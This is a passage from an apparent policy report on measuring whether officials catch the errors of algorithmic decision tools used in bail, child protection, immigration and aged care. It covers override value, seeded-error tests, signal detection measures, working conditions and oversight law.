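An agency can measure override value, which is the number of errors that overrides correct minus the number they introduce, per 100 overrides. In the earlier notation, it is $100 \times (C - H)/(C + H)$. Official A's override value is 100 and Official B's is −80.

The agency should start by recording the reason for each override when the official makes it, before anyone knows the outcome. One precedent is the form for judges to explain their bail decisions in the UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Bail Reform in North Carolina* (2020), which evaluates a new decision tool in one judicial district and reports results for each magistrate.

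A short list of reasons for overriding the tool is enough for most cases. The official could report that the tool used a wrong fact, that it lacked a relevant fact, that it gave a known fact the wrong weight, or that the law required a different result. The official should also identify the evidence so that a reviewer can check it. If officials often override the tool only to give more weight to facts it already counts, the evaluator should look closely at whether those overrides improve decisions.

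Recording a reason for an override should take less than a minute. If it takes much longer, officials may follow the tool to avoid the work, or change its inputs, as some did in Virginia. Asking for a reason in a random sample of cases where officials followed the tool would make overriding less burdensome by comparison.

The evaluator then needs to find out which overrides were right. A court with randomly assigned cases and a suitable later event can use the method from the mid-Atlantic study. Most other agencies will need reviewers to decide a sample of the overridden cases again, without seeing the official's decision or the tool's recommendation. If there are only two possible outcomes, the reviewers' answer will match either the official's or the tool's.

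The evaluator should do this separately for each direction. Suppose officials make 1,000 overrides in a year and reviewers decide 150 of each kind again:

| | Harsher than the tool | More lenient than the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in the year | 700 | 300 |
| Overrides reviewed | 150 | 150 |
| Corrected an error | 60 (40%) | 105 (70%) |
| Introduced an error | 90 (60%) | 45 (30%) |
| Override value | −20 | +40 |
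| Estimated change in wrong decisions | +140 | −120 |

Overall, the overrides add about 20 wrong decisions. Requiring a second opinion on harsher overrides and leaving the lenient ones alone would be better than restricting all of them, which an agency might do if it looked only at the total. If one kind of error does more damage than the other, the agency should also give it more weight.

Results for individual officials need more caution. Suppose each of 50 officials is right in exactly half of their overrides, and reviewers check ten overrides from each. About three officials will be right in two or fewer of the ten by chance. Even with 37,855 cases, Angelova and colleagues found that their estimates for single judges were generally too imprecise to show how each judge was performing.

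Pooling reduces this problem by moving each official's result towards the average, with the largest adjustments for officials with the fewest cases:

$$\text{pooled rate} = w \times \text{own rate} + (1 - w) \times \text{average rate}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance in true ability between officials, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that chance adds to this official's rate. The evaluator can estimate $\tau^2$ by taking the variance between officials' observed rates and subtracting the part that chance would produce.

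Suppose the average official is right in 50% of overrides, with a standard deviation in true ability of 10 points. If an official is right in 2 of 10 reviewed overrides, the weight on the official's own record, $w$, is about 0.29 and the pooled rate is 41%, which is not much evidence of a problem. If the official is right in 20 of 100, $w$ is 0.8 and the pooled rate is 26%, which is much more worrying. The agency should still check a second period, and whether the official gets harder cases, before acting.

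An official can have a high override value without catching most of the tool's errors. Official A has the highest possible value but still lets 50 of the tool's 100 errors stand, and an official whose only override all year was correct would have the same value. The evaluator should therefore report the number of errors corrected alongside the override value.

The results can help the agency improve both its officials' decisions and the tool. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the people they released who went on to commit misconduct, and teaching them to focus on relevant facts that the tool leaves out. If the best officials keep overriding the tool because of the same missing fact, its designers could add that fact and test whether the tool's recommendations improve.

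## Testing whether officials catch the tool's errors

To measure how many of the tool's errors officials catch, an evaluator needs many cases in which the tool was clearly wrong, and ordinary records contain few. Suppose an official decides 400 cases a year and the tool is wrong in 2% of them, or eight. If the official catches four, the records will mix those overrides with others made for different reasons, and the four misses will look like ordinary agreement. Blind re-decision finds such cases slowly, because a random sample of 384 would also contain only about eight.

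Sometimes a tool breaks while officials are using it, and investigators can later work out what it should have shown. An agency can also create test cases by seeding a tool's output with known errors, which it intercepts before they affect anyone.

### A fault at a child-protection hotline

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-protection hotline workers a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 using county records about the family. The workers decide which calls to investigate. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

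The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly been returning zeros for some facts. Most of the scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw up to December 2017 with the scores the tool should have produced.

| Calls | Share that workers sent for investigation |
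|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers corrected best for scores that were too low. When a call should have had the mandatory label, they investigated it about equally often whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' findings support these decisions. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11–15, the county accepted more than half of the families for services if the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families. Workers did not clearly correct for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

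The 57% does not measure how often workers deferred to the tool. Workers investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after the tool arrived, so they would have investigated some of the wrongly labelled calls anyway. Some of those calls may also have warranted investigation, because the score is only one of the things a worker should consider.

The study also doesn't show that workers noticed the fault. They could hear the allegation and look up the family's correct history, so they could have reached a sensible decision without realising the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and that new staff might not do as well.

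Mistakes by people can provide similar evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland courts, where human error had made some sentencing recommendations too high or too low. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow those that were too low for violent offences. An evaluator should therefore measure how well officials catch errors in each direction.

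An agency can learn from accidental faults only if it has stored exactly what officials saw. It also can't choose when a fault happens or which errors result.

### False threats in airport luggage

Airports run planned tests of their screeners with a system called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the threat, the system displays a message that it was artificial, and the screener looks at the bag again without it. The system also displays a message if the screener misses the threat. Managers can then calculate detection rates for different kinds of threat and, over time, for individual screeners.

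An agency can copy several parts of this system by testing officials during ordinary work, giving them immediate feedback and making sure nobody acts on the false information. But a screener sees hundreds of bags in a shift and spends only seconds on each, while a caseworker may spend hours on a file and encounter only a few seeded errors a year.

Case files also make it harder to define an error. A picture of a gun is a threat in any bag, but a missing sentence in a summary matters only if the rest of the file makes it relevant. A summary tool also doesn't recommend an outcome that the caseworker could reject, so the agency needs another way to tell whether the caseworker caught an error. If the agency removes an applicant's earlier arrest from a summary, it could count the error as caught when the caseworker reports the omission or deals with the arrest in the written decision.

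Detection rates also cover only the errors the agency thought to include in the test. Airport screeners who are good at finding the weapons in the image library may be poor at finding a new kind of bomb. Caseworkers who reliably notice a wrong date may overlook an omission.

### Separating skill from caution

An official who objected to everything would catch every error, so the evaluator also needs to know how often officials override correct outputs. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two. The hit rate is the share of the tool's errors that an official catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the official wrongly overrides. Sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well the official tells the two kinds of output apart:

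$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}).$$

The function $z$ gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given percentage of values fall, so $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(5\%)$ is about −1.64. The theory assumes that each output seems suspicious to the official to some degree, and that wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average. The measure $d'$ is the difference in average suspicion between wrong and correct outputs, in standard deviations. The official objects when suspicion passes a threshold, which lies $-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$ standard deviations above the average for correct outputs.

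In the earlier two-by-two example, Official B overrode 5% of the tool's wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones, which gives a $d'$ of zero. Consider two more capable officials, X and Y:

| | Official X | Official Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Threshold for objecting | 1.64 | 2.33 |
| Hit rate if the false-alarm rate were 5% | 70% | 56% |

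X is better at recognising errors, but most of the difference in hit rates comes from Y's reluctance to object. If Y objected as readily as X, Y would catch 56% of errors instead of 30%. The remaining 14 points of the gap reflect a difference in skill, so training Y to read files better would leave most of the gap in place.

Whether Y should object more often depends on how often the tool is wrong. If there are only two possible outcomes, the number of wrong decisions in 1,000 cases would be:

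| Errors by the tool | Wrong decisions by X | Wrong decisions by Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | 24 |
| 100 | 75 | 79 |
| 200 | 100 | 148 |

With a tool that makes 20 errors, both officials do worse than they would by always following it. X does much worse, despite having the higher sensitivity, because the 14 errors X catches don't make up for all the correct recommendations X overrides. The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

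Seeded errors measure only the hit rate. To estimate the false-alarm rate, the evaluator needs cases in which the tool was right, and blind re-decision can supply many of them.

Small tests give rough results. If officials catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, the hit rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 80%. Even if the false-alarm rate were known to be exactly 5%, $d'$ could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.5. The interval should be wider if a few officials handled most of the seeded cases. An agency would need about 350 seeded errors before a change and another 350 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 70% to 60%.

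### Changing a right answer, or missing a shared mistake

A hit rate does not show how the tool affected the official's judgement. An official who accepts a wrong recommendation may have abandoned a correct view, or may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates these cases by comparing people's answers before and after they see the advice, as Portela and colleagues did with RisCanvi.

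Their two measures cover only cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice is right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person changes to match the correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice.

Suppose an official is initially wrong in 30 cases where the tool is right, and switches to the tool's answer in 18 of them. In another 20 cases the official is initially right and the tool is wrong, and the official keeps the original answer in 15. Relative AI reliance is 60% and relative self-reliance is 75%. The tool's advice has corrected 18 mistakes and caused five.

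These measures leave out cases where the official and the tool make the same mistake. That is reasonable when studying influence, since nobody can tell whether the official relied on the tool, but the person affected still gets a wrong decision. People's first answers may also be less accurate than usual if they know they will see the tool's advice afterward.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two reasons for poor decisions: following the tool too often or too rarely, and following it in the wrong cases. It compares officials' choices, in cases where their own answer differs from the tool's, with the best choices that could be made using the same information.

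In the earlier example of 260 disagreements, the tool is right 180 times and the official 80 times. Suppose an ideal decision-maker, using clues in the files, would follow the tool in 200 of these cases, reject it in 60, and be right in 220 of the 260.

| | Follows the tool | Right | Lost by following too often or too rarely | Lost by following in the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 200 | 220 | 0 | 0 |
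| Official who always follows | 260 | 180 | 40 | 0 |
| Official who chooses badly | 200 | 160 | 0 | 60 |

The official in the last row follows the tool exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, so advice to trust it less or more would be useless. This official needs help recognising which recommendations are wrong.

Guo and colleagues used this method to re-examine an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it somewhat too much, but this only slightly reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the participants'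 judgments.

An ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate. If every file is unique, an analyst who picks the best choice in each case from the known answers will set an impossibly high standard. Guo and colleagues therefore also grouped similar cases together, which gives a more cautious estimate, and reached the same conclusions. An agency with only a few hundred test cases would probably do better to start with hit and false-alarm rates.

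### What experiments have found about automation bias

In a set of Dutch experiments, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of its source.

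A later experiment in the series, with civil servants, again found no automation bias but did not find this selective use of advice. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination.

These results are less reassuring about deference than they appear. If people follow a wrong algorithm and a wrong expert equally often, the experiment will find no special bias towards machines, even though the errors go uncorrected. An agency should therefore measure how many errors officials catch, as well as whether they would trust a human adviser just as much. It could also test whether officials follow the tool selectively by placing the same error in similar files for applicants of different nationalities and comparing how often officials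 catch it.

Explanations don't reliably make people better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on several kinds of data, participants corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the share of trials in which people handled the advice correctly, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on how it was presented. But they had no clearly different effect on people's willingness to follow right and wrong advice. This looks more like a change in how readily people object than an improvement in their ability to tell right advice from wrong. If a supplier adds explanations to a tool, the agency should check both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate before calling it a safeguard.

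Most of the evidence comes from people who don't do the job. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice appropriately. Twenty used lay participants, and seven used simulated AI. Methods that made people think before accepting advice, such as asking for their own answer first, tended to help, while several common kinds of explanation had no effect. Trained officials may do better because they know the rules, or worse because they are used to the tool being right.

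Short experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of long use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who rely on automation for long periods lose some of the skills they need to supervise it. They focus on software agents that carry out many steps on their own, and much of their argument draws on other kinds of work. This gives agencies a reason to test caseworkers' skills, but doesn't show that those skills have declined. An agency could test them by seeding errors of similar difficulty every year and comparing staff who learned the job before the tool arrived with those who learned it afterwards.

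### Seeding errors without harming anyone

De-Arteaga and colleagues write that a randomised field trial of wrong scores at a child-protection hotline would be unethical. They are right about any test that lets a false score affect a child. Seeding is defensible only if the agency can intercept every seeded case, and some decisions are too urgent for that. A hotline could use recorded calls in training sessions instead, although workers may behave differently when they know no child is at risk.

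For less urgent work, the case system should hold every decision on a seeded file until someone has removed the error. As soon as the official submits a decision, the system can reveal the test and show the correct output, and the official can decide the case again. A small team outside the office should keep a list of the seeded files and check each day that no decision has gone out with the error still in the file. If the system fails, the decision should stay on hold.

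The false information should never enter the person's permanent record or the data used to train the tool. If even a short delay would cause harm, the agency can add copies of closed cases with new names and dates to the queue.

The test errors should resemble ones the tool makes. An agency can collect these from blind re-decisions and successful appeals, and use them in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The faulty summaries that specialists removed from the Home Office pilot would have been good material. Invented errors, such as a summary that gives the applicant the wrong sex, are often too obvious and make officials look more vigilant than they are.

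A seeded error should also be possible to find. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, as well as on the person's ability and what the person can do about them. Before using a seeded error, the agency should give a few experienced people the same file and plenty of time to look for it. If they can't find it, an official's failure to find it would have more to do with the file than with the official.

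Managers should tell staff that testing takes place, what it is for and who will see the results, but not which files contain errors. Staff will find out after the first test anyway, and a secret programme could make them suspicious of every odd-looking file.

Managers should also avoid punishing anyone for a single miss. An official who normally catches 70% of errors has about a 15% chance of catching five or fewer out of ten. Punishment would also encourage officials to object at the slightest doubt or to warn one another about seeded files. Repeated misses of the same kind are more informative, especially when many officials make them, because the cause may be a confusing screen or a gap in training.

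### When officials expect a test

Officials who know that any file might contain a planted error may read more carefully. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. If the agency tests permanently, this is a benefit, and the measured hit rate fairly describes how the office now works. It would be misleading to apply that rate to an office that doesn't test, or to assume that officials will stay as careful after testing stops.

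Officials who expect a test could also object more often without getting better at recognising errors. Suppose Official X's $d'$ stays at 2.2, but X lowers the threshold for objecting until the false-alarm rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The hit rate would rise from 70% to about 81%. But if the tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, X's wrong decisions would increase from 75 to 109, more than the 100 that would result from following every recommendation. An agency that publishes only the share of seeded errors caught would report the higher hit rate but not the additional wrong decisions.

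The number of seeded errors matters too, because people search less well for things they rarely find. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005 by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Many experiments on AI advice use far more errors than an official would meet at work. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, half of the advice was wrong by design, although the AI was normally right 86% of the time. An agency whose tool is wrong in 2% of cases should seed few enough errors to keep the total close to 2%. In an office that makes 20,000 decisions a year, 60 seeded errors would add only 0.3 percentage points.

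Some officials may learn to recognise the tests, perhaps because the seeded errors read differently from the rest of a summary. The evaluator can check for this by comparing how often officials catch seeded errors with how often they catch real errors of the same kind, which reviewers later find through blind re-decision. If officials caught 70% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the real ones, the seeded errors were probably too easy to spot or recognisable as tests.

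The agency can find out whether testing changes officials' behaviour by introducing it first in randomly chosen offices. Reviewers can then re-decide a sample of cases without planted errors from offices with and without testing. If testing makes officials more careful in general, the tested offices should have made fewer wrong decisions in these cases.

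## Whether officials have the time, information and authority to disagree

Tests can show that officials miss half of a tool's mistakes without showing why. The officials may have ten minutes for a file that takes an hour to read, or the software may give them no way to record a different answer. These problems need different remedies, so an evaluator should examine officials' working conditions as well as their results. Some conditions make effective oversight impossible, but officials may still miss mistakes when they have enough time, information and authority.

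*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which exhaustion can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. An evaluator can measure most of these.

| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes available per case, and minutes needed to read the file | Less time than a careful reader needs |
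| Caseload | Cases per official, and any targets | Officials can meet the target only by skipping documents |
| Order of work | Whether the official opened the main evidence before the recommendation | Evidence opened afterwards or never |
| Information | How often the official knows a relevant fact that the tool lacks | The official sees only the tool's own inputs |
| Power | Which outcomes the official can record | No way to record some lawful outcomes |
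| Cost of disagreeing | Extra minutes, signatures and blame | Rejecting advice is much harder than accepting it |

### Time to read the file

The agency can find out how long a case needs by asking a few experienced officials to work through a sample of files without a deadline. It should time simple and complex cases separately, because a combined average doesn't show which files officials have to rush.

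Reading speed gives a rough minimum for the time a case needs. A 50-page interview transcript with 300 words on a page takes about 63 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If the caseworker also needs 45 minutes for other evidence and 90 to write the decision, the case takes 198 minutes. A target of 12 decisions in 30 hours of weekly casework allows 150 minutes for each. A summary that safely saved 23 minutes would still leave the caseworker 25 minutes short. Lowering the target to nine decisions would help, because it would allow 200 minutes for each, but telling the caseworker to be more vigilant would not help much.

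In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge. An agency with too little time for full checks could also be selective, but only where the law allows officials to leave some evidence unread.

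The Home Office does not allow this in asylum cases, and Norris told Parliament that quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every document. But a legal opinion for the Open Rights Group criticised the lack of safeguards requiring caseworkers to check AI output against the original material, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*. These accounts are compatible, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary. A general duty to read everything also depends on caseworkers having enough time to do it.

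### Why time and click logs are weak evidence

Case-management software can record when an official opened each document and for how long. These logs are better evidence that a check was missed than that one took place. An official who had a 50-page transcript open for four minutes probably did not read all of it, but one who had it open for 70 minutes may have read it carefully or been away from their desk.

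Even a short viewing time can mislead, because the official may have printed the document or conducted the interview in person. The order of clicks can also mislead. An official who opens the evidence first has the chance to form an independent view, but may close the transcript without reading it and go straight to the summary. If managers start to judge staff by the logs, staff will learn to leave documents open.

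An evaluator can check whether logged reading times are informative by comparing them with how well officials catch errors planted in the summary. If officials who spend longer on the transcript catch more of these errors, a short reading time is a useful warning sign in that office. If they don't, the agency has no reason to set a minimum reading time.

### Knowing something the tool does not

An official who sees only the tool's inputs can still disagree about how much weight they deserve, but cannot supply a missing fact or correct a false one. The Dane County commissioner could learn new facts at the hearing, and the Colorado child-protection teams could read the new allegation. Reviewers can measure this advantage by recording, in a sample of files, how often the tool lacked a relevant fact and whether the official had access to it.

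The person affected by a decision often knows the fact that the official is missing. An asylum applicant could spot an omission from an interview summary in minutes, but according to the legal opinion, applicants do not see the summaries and apparently aren't told that AI is involved. Showing applicants the summaries would give caseworkers information that more training could not.

Officials also need to know how the tool tends to fail. The Home Office has refused to provide information about staff training on its asylum tools, and the Electronic Immigration Network reports that the department has given contradictory answers about training and testing. An evaluator should ask for the training materials and then test whether staff can describe the tool's common errors.

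### When rejecting advice takes more work

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is a Home Office tool that applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends an enforcement step for a caseworker to consider, such as preparing someone's removal from the UK. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed it among the tools the UK was using or trialling in October 2026.

Caseworkers using IPIC must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, describes training guides in which the caseworker picks the reason from a menu that includes "reason not listed". A box for further explanation is optional. After rejecting a recommendation, the caseworker must also update other records so that the tool does not recommend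 the same step again. In some uses of IPIC, caseworkers have 20 days to reverse a rejection but only five to reverse an acceptance.

Privacy International argues that these features push staff towards rubber-stamping. In a dispute over access to its records, described in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. It also said that after a recommendation is accepted, someone must still enter the action in the main casework systems before it happens. The training guides explain that reasons for rejection help the department find faults in the rules and data.

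Rejecting a recommendation takes an extra step, but the effect of that step is unknown. If accepting one creates more work later, the process as a whole might favour rejection, so an evaluator should time both routes from start to finish. A Home Office evaluation found that staff accepted more recommendations than under the previous system, but that could mean either better recommendations or less scrutiny. The department's yearly checks on random samples cover the data and the rules, not whether caseworkers reject the right recommendations.

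The Home Office could test this by requiring officials in randomly chosen teams to give a reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. If rejections rose from 5% to 8%, the form had probably been discouraging disagreement. Deciding cases from both groups again, blind, would show whether decisions had improved.

Another Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, made recommendations about people who had to wear a GPS ankle tag while on immigration bail. It could recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker, but not ending the monitoring. According to Privacy International, the review form had no standard section for ending it either, and caseworkers could not shorten the minimum tagging period set by the tool's "harm score". Over about three months in 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews and ended monitoring in 0.9% of them. That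 figure doesn't show how many people should have come off monitoring, but an evaluator could see from the form alone that caseworkers had little chance to propose ending it. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023, although a letter it sent in May 2024 still referred to an automated recommendation.

### Australia's ban on overrides

Australia bars assessors from overriding the software that sets older people's home-care funding. An assessor gathers information about a person's health and circumstances and enters it in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which assigns one of eight funding levels. The government says the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI, according to HelloCare (2025). Guidance from May 2025 still said assessors could adjust the result. But a Senate inquiry heard that officials had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove that power, according to The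 Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

Internal emails from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) give a legal basis for the ban. Officials must set funding levels by the criteria and methods in the rules, so they have no separate discretion over the result. Yet The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has also blamed assessors when the tool produces a wrong result. Blaming an assessor is reasonable if they entered a wrong fact, but not if the formula mishandled correct facts.

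In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had run the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors could not change a result even when they thought it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, but the minister rejected a broad override, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to allow overrides.

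A ban on overrides can make funding more consistent across the country, and the mid-Atlantic bail judges show that overrides can make decisions worse. But a ban also removes the easiest way to correct a result when a person's needs don't fit the form. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that an industry body says it has more than 150 examples of incorrect results. These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

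If assessors are banned from overriding the tool, the agreement rate is always 100%, so it contains no information. The department could instead ask assessors to record the level they would have chosen, without changing anyone's funding. Suppose they disagree with the tool in 200 of 1,000 cases, and independent clinicians who reassess those people side with the assessor in 140, with the tool in 40 and with neither in 20. Allowing overrides would have corrected 140 errors and introduced 40. The department should count disagreements in both directions, because the bill the Senate passed would allow overrides only when the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority.

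The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the department is also adding a function that lets assessors edit an assessment afterwards. This will help if the first version contained a mistake. But assessors who can change the answers but not the result may adjust the answers until the result looks right to them, as some RisCanvi users did, so the department should keep every version.

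### What the law requires

Few laws on human oversight require an agency to measure whether the oversight works. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. Under EU regulators' guidance, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", which means the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

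Having an official sign off on a decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. Privacy International argues that the same reasoning should apply to scores used within a government department, which is plausible but goes beyond the facts of the case. A very high agreement rate could support such a claim, but it could also occur if officials reached the same answers without drawing on the tool.

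Courts can also examine the conditions of review. Privacy International cites a 2023 Amsterdam ruling against Uber, which had dismissed drivers after software flagged possible fraud. The court found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic. Reviewers had not examined all the relevant information, drivers could not give their side, and Uber had not shown that the reviewers had the necessary knowledge or training. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so an agency with no evidence about its reviewers is taking a legal risk. But the GDPR does not specify how many errors reviewers must catch.

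The EU AI Act is more specific about design and staffing. Under Article 14, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". These duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as asylum and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

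An agency could use job descriptions and training records to argue that it has met Article 26. Showing that oversight is effective would be hard without testing it, but neither article prescribes a test such as seeded errors or blind re-decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the Act gives limited practical guidance. The Act also generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a tool like Australia's could fall outside it while still making decisions that Article 22 covers.

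In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with more permissive rules. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and many such decisions are lawful if people can challenge them and get a human to intervene. In AI guidance written under the earlier law, the regulator advises organisations to analyse how often and why staff accept or reject a tool's output. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if staff routinely agree with the tool and cannot show that they really assessed its output. This advice comes close to requiring measurement, but an agency could satisfy much of it with agreement rates and written reasons, neither of which shows whether staff were right.

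The government's AI Playbook also calls for meaningful human control. But the Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles for its asylum tools, and that it cited the pilots in its explanation. These came before the Playbook, but the full rollouts came after it.

US federal agencies have faced stronger testing rules since April 2025, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these tools before use, monitor them, train and assess the people who operate them, and ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability". An agency could reasonably use these tests to check how well officials catch errors, but the memo sets no minimum standard for this. It also does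 not apply to state courts, which make most US bail decisions.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. They struggle to judge how accurate a recommendation is, follow some bad advice and override some good advice. Requiring "meaningful" oversight does not make them able to provide it.

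Green is more concerned that human review makes a flawed tool easier to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about errors by saying that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that official, who may have had neither the time nor the information to prevent it. On this view, a weak oversight rule can be worse than none, because without it the agency would have to defend the tool on its merits.

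The evidence supports Green's doubts about assuming that oversight works, but it doesn't show that people are generally unable to do it. The Dane County commissioner made better decisions than the tool would have made alone, and child-protection workers in Allegheny County often acted correctly when a fault had made scores too low. But most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than the tool would have done alone. Results depend on the tool, the task and the people, so success in one office is little reason to trust oversight in another.

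Green would put the burden on institutions. Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before the agency could proceed. Officials would no longer have to make up for a bad tool by being unusually vigilant, and an agency could count their presence as a safeguard only if it could show that they catch errors.

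Requiring proof has difficulties too. An agency cannot fully test oversight before anyone uses the tool, so it would need to start with closed cases and then run a small trial in which it checks every decision before putting it into effect. Small agencies may need to share the cost with others that use the same software. An agency that produces its own proof also has a reason to be lenient, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals was with its accuracy rate. An outside body should therefore choose the sample, hold the answer key, and have the power to suspend the tool if the agency fails to produce the evidence.

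## Putting the indicators together for one agency

An agency that had to prove its oversight works would need several of these tests together, because a single result rarely shows whether the fault lies with the tool, the officials or their working conditions. The plan below is for an invented agency where 100 officials decide 50,000 disability benefit claims a year, and a tool recommends granting or refusing each one. The results are also invented, but the main cost figure comes from a real audit programme.

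### A year's measurements

The agency shows officials the recommendation in a random 90% of claims (45,000) and withholds it in the other 10% (5,000).

The agency can estimate how much staff time reviews take from Benefit Accuracy Measurement, a US programme in which states audit random samples of their decisions on unemployment benefits. The Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement A* (2024) estimates that staff spend 10.2 hours on each payment they audit and 6.5–6.9 hours on each refusal, or 8.4 hours on average. That average is only a rough guide, because those investigators also contact claimants and employers, while a blind re-decision needs two people to read the same file.

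| Indicator | Data | Yearly sample | Staff time | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among all decisions | Blind re-decision of claims where officials saw the recommendation, combined with the next row | 400 | 3,360 hours | Reviewers excuse errors or drop awkward cases |
| Effect of showing the recommendation | Blind re-decision of claims where officials did not see it | 400 | 3,360 hours | Staff move easy claims into one arm |
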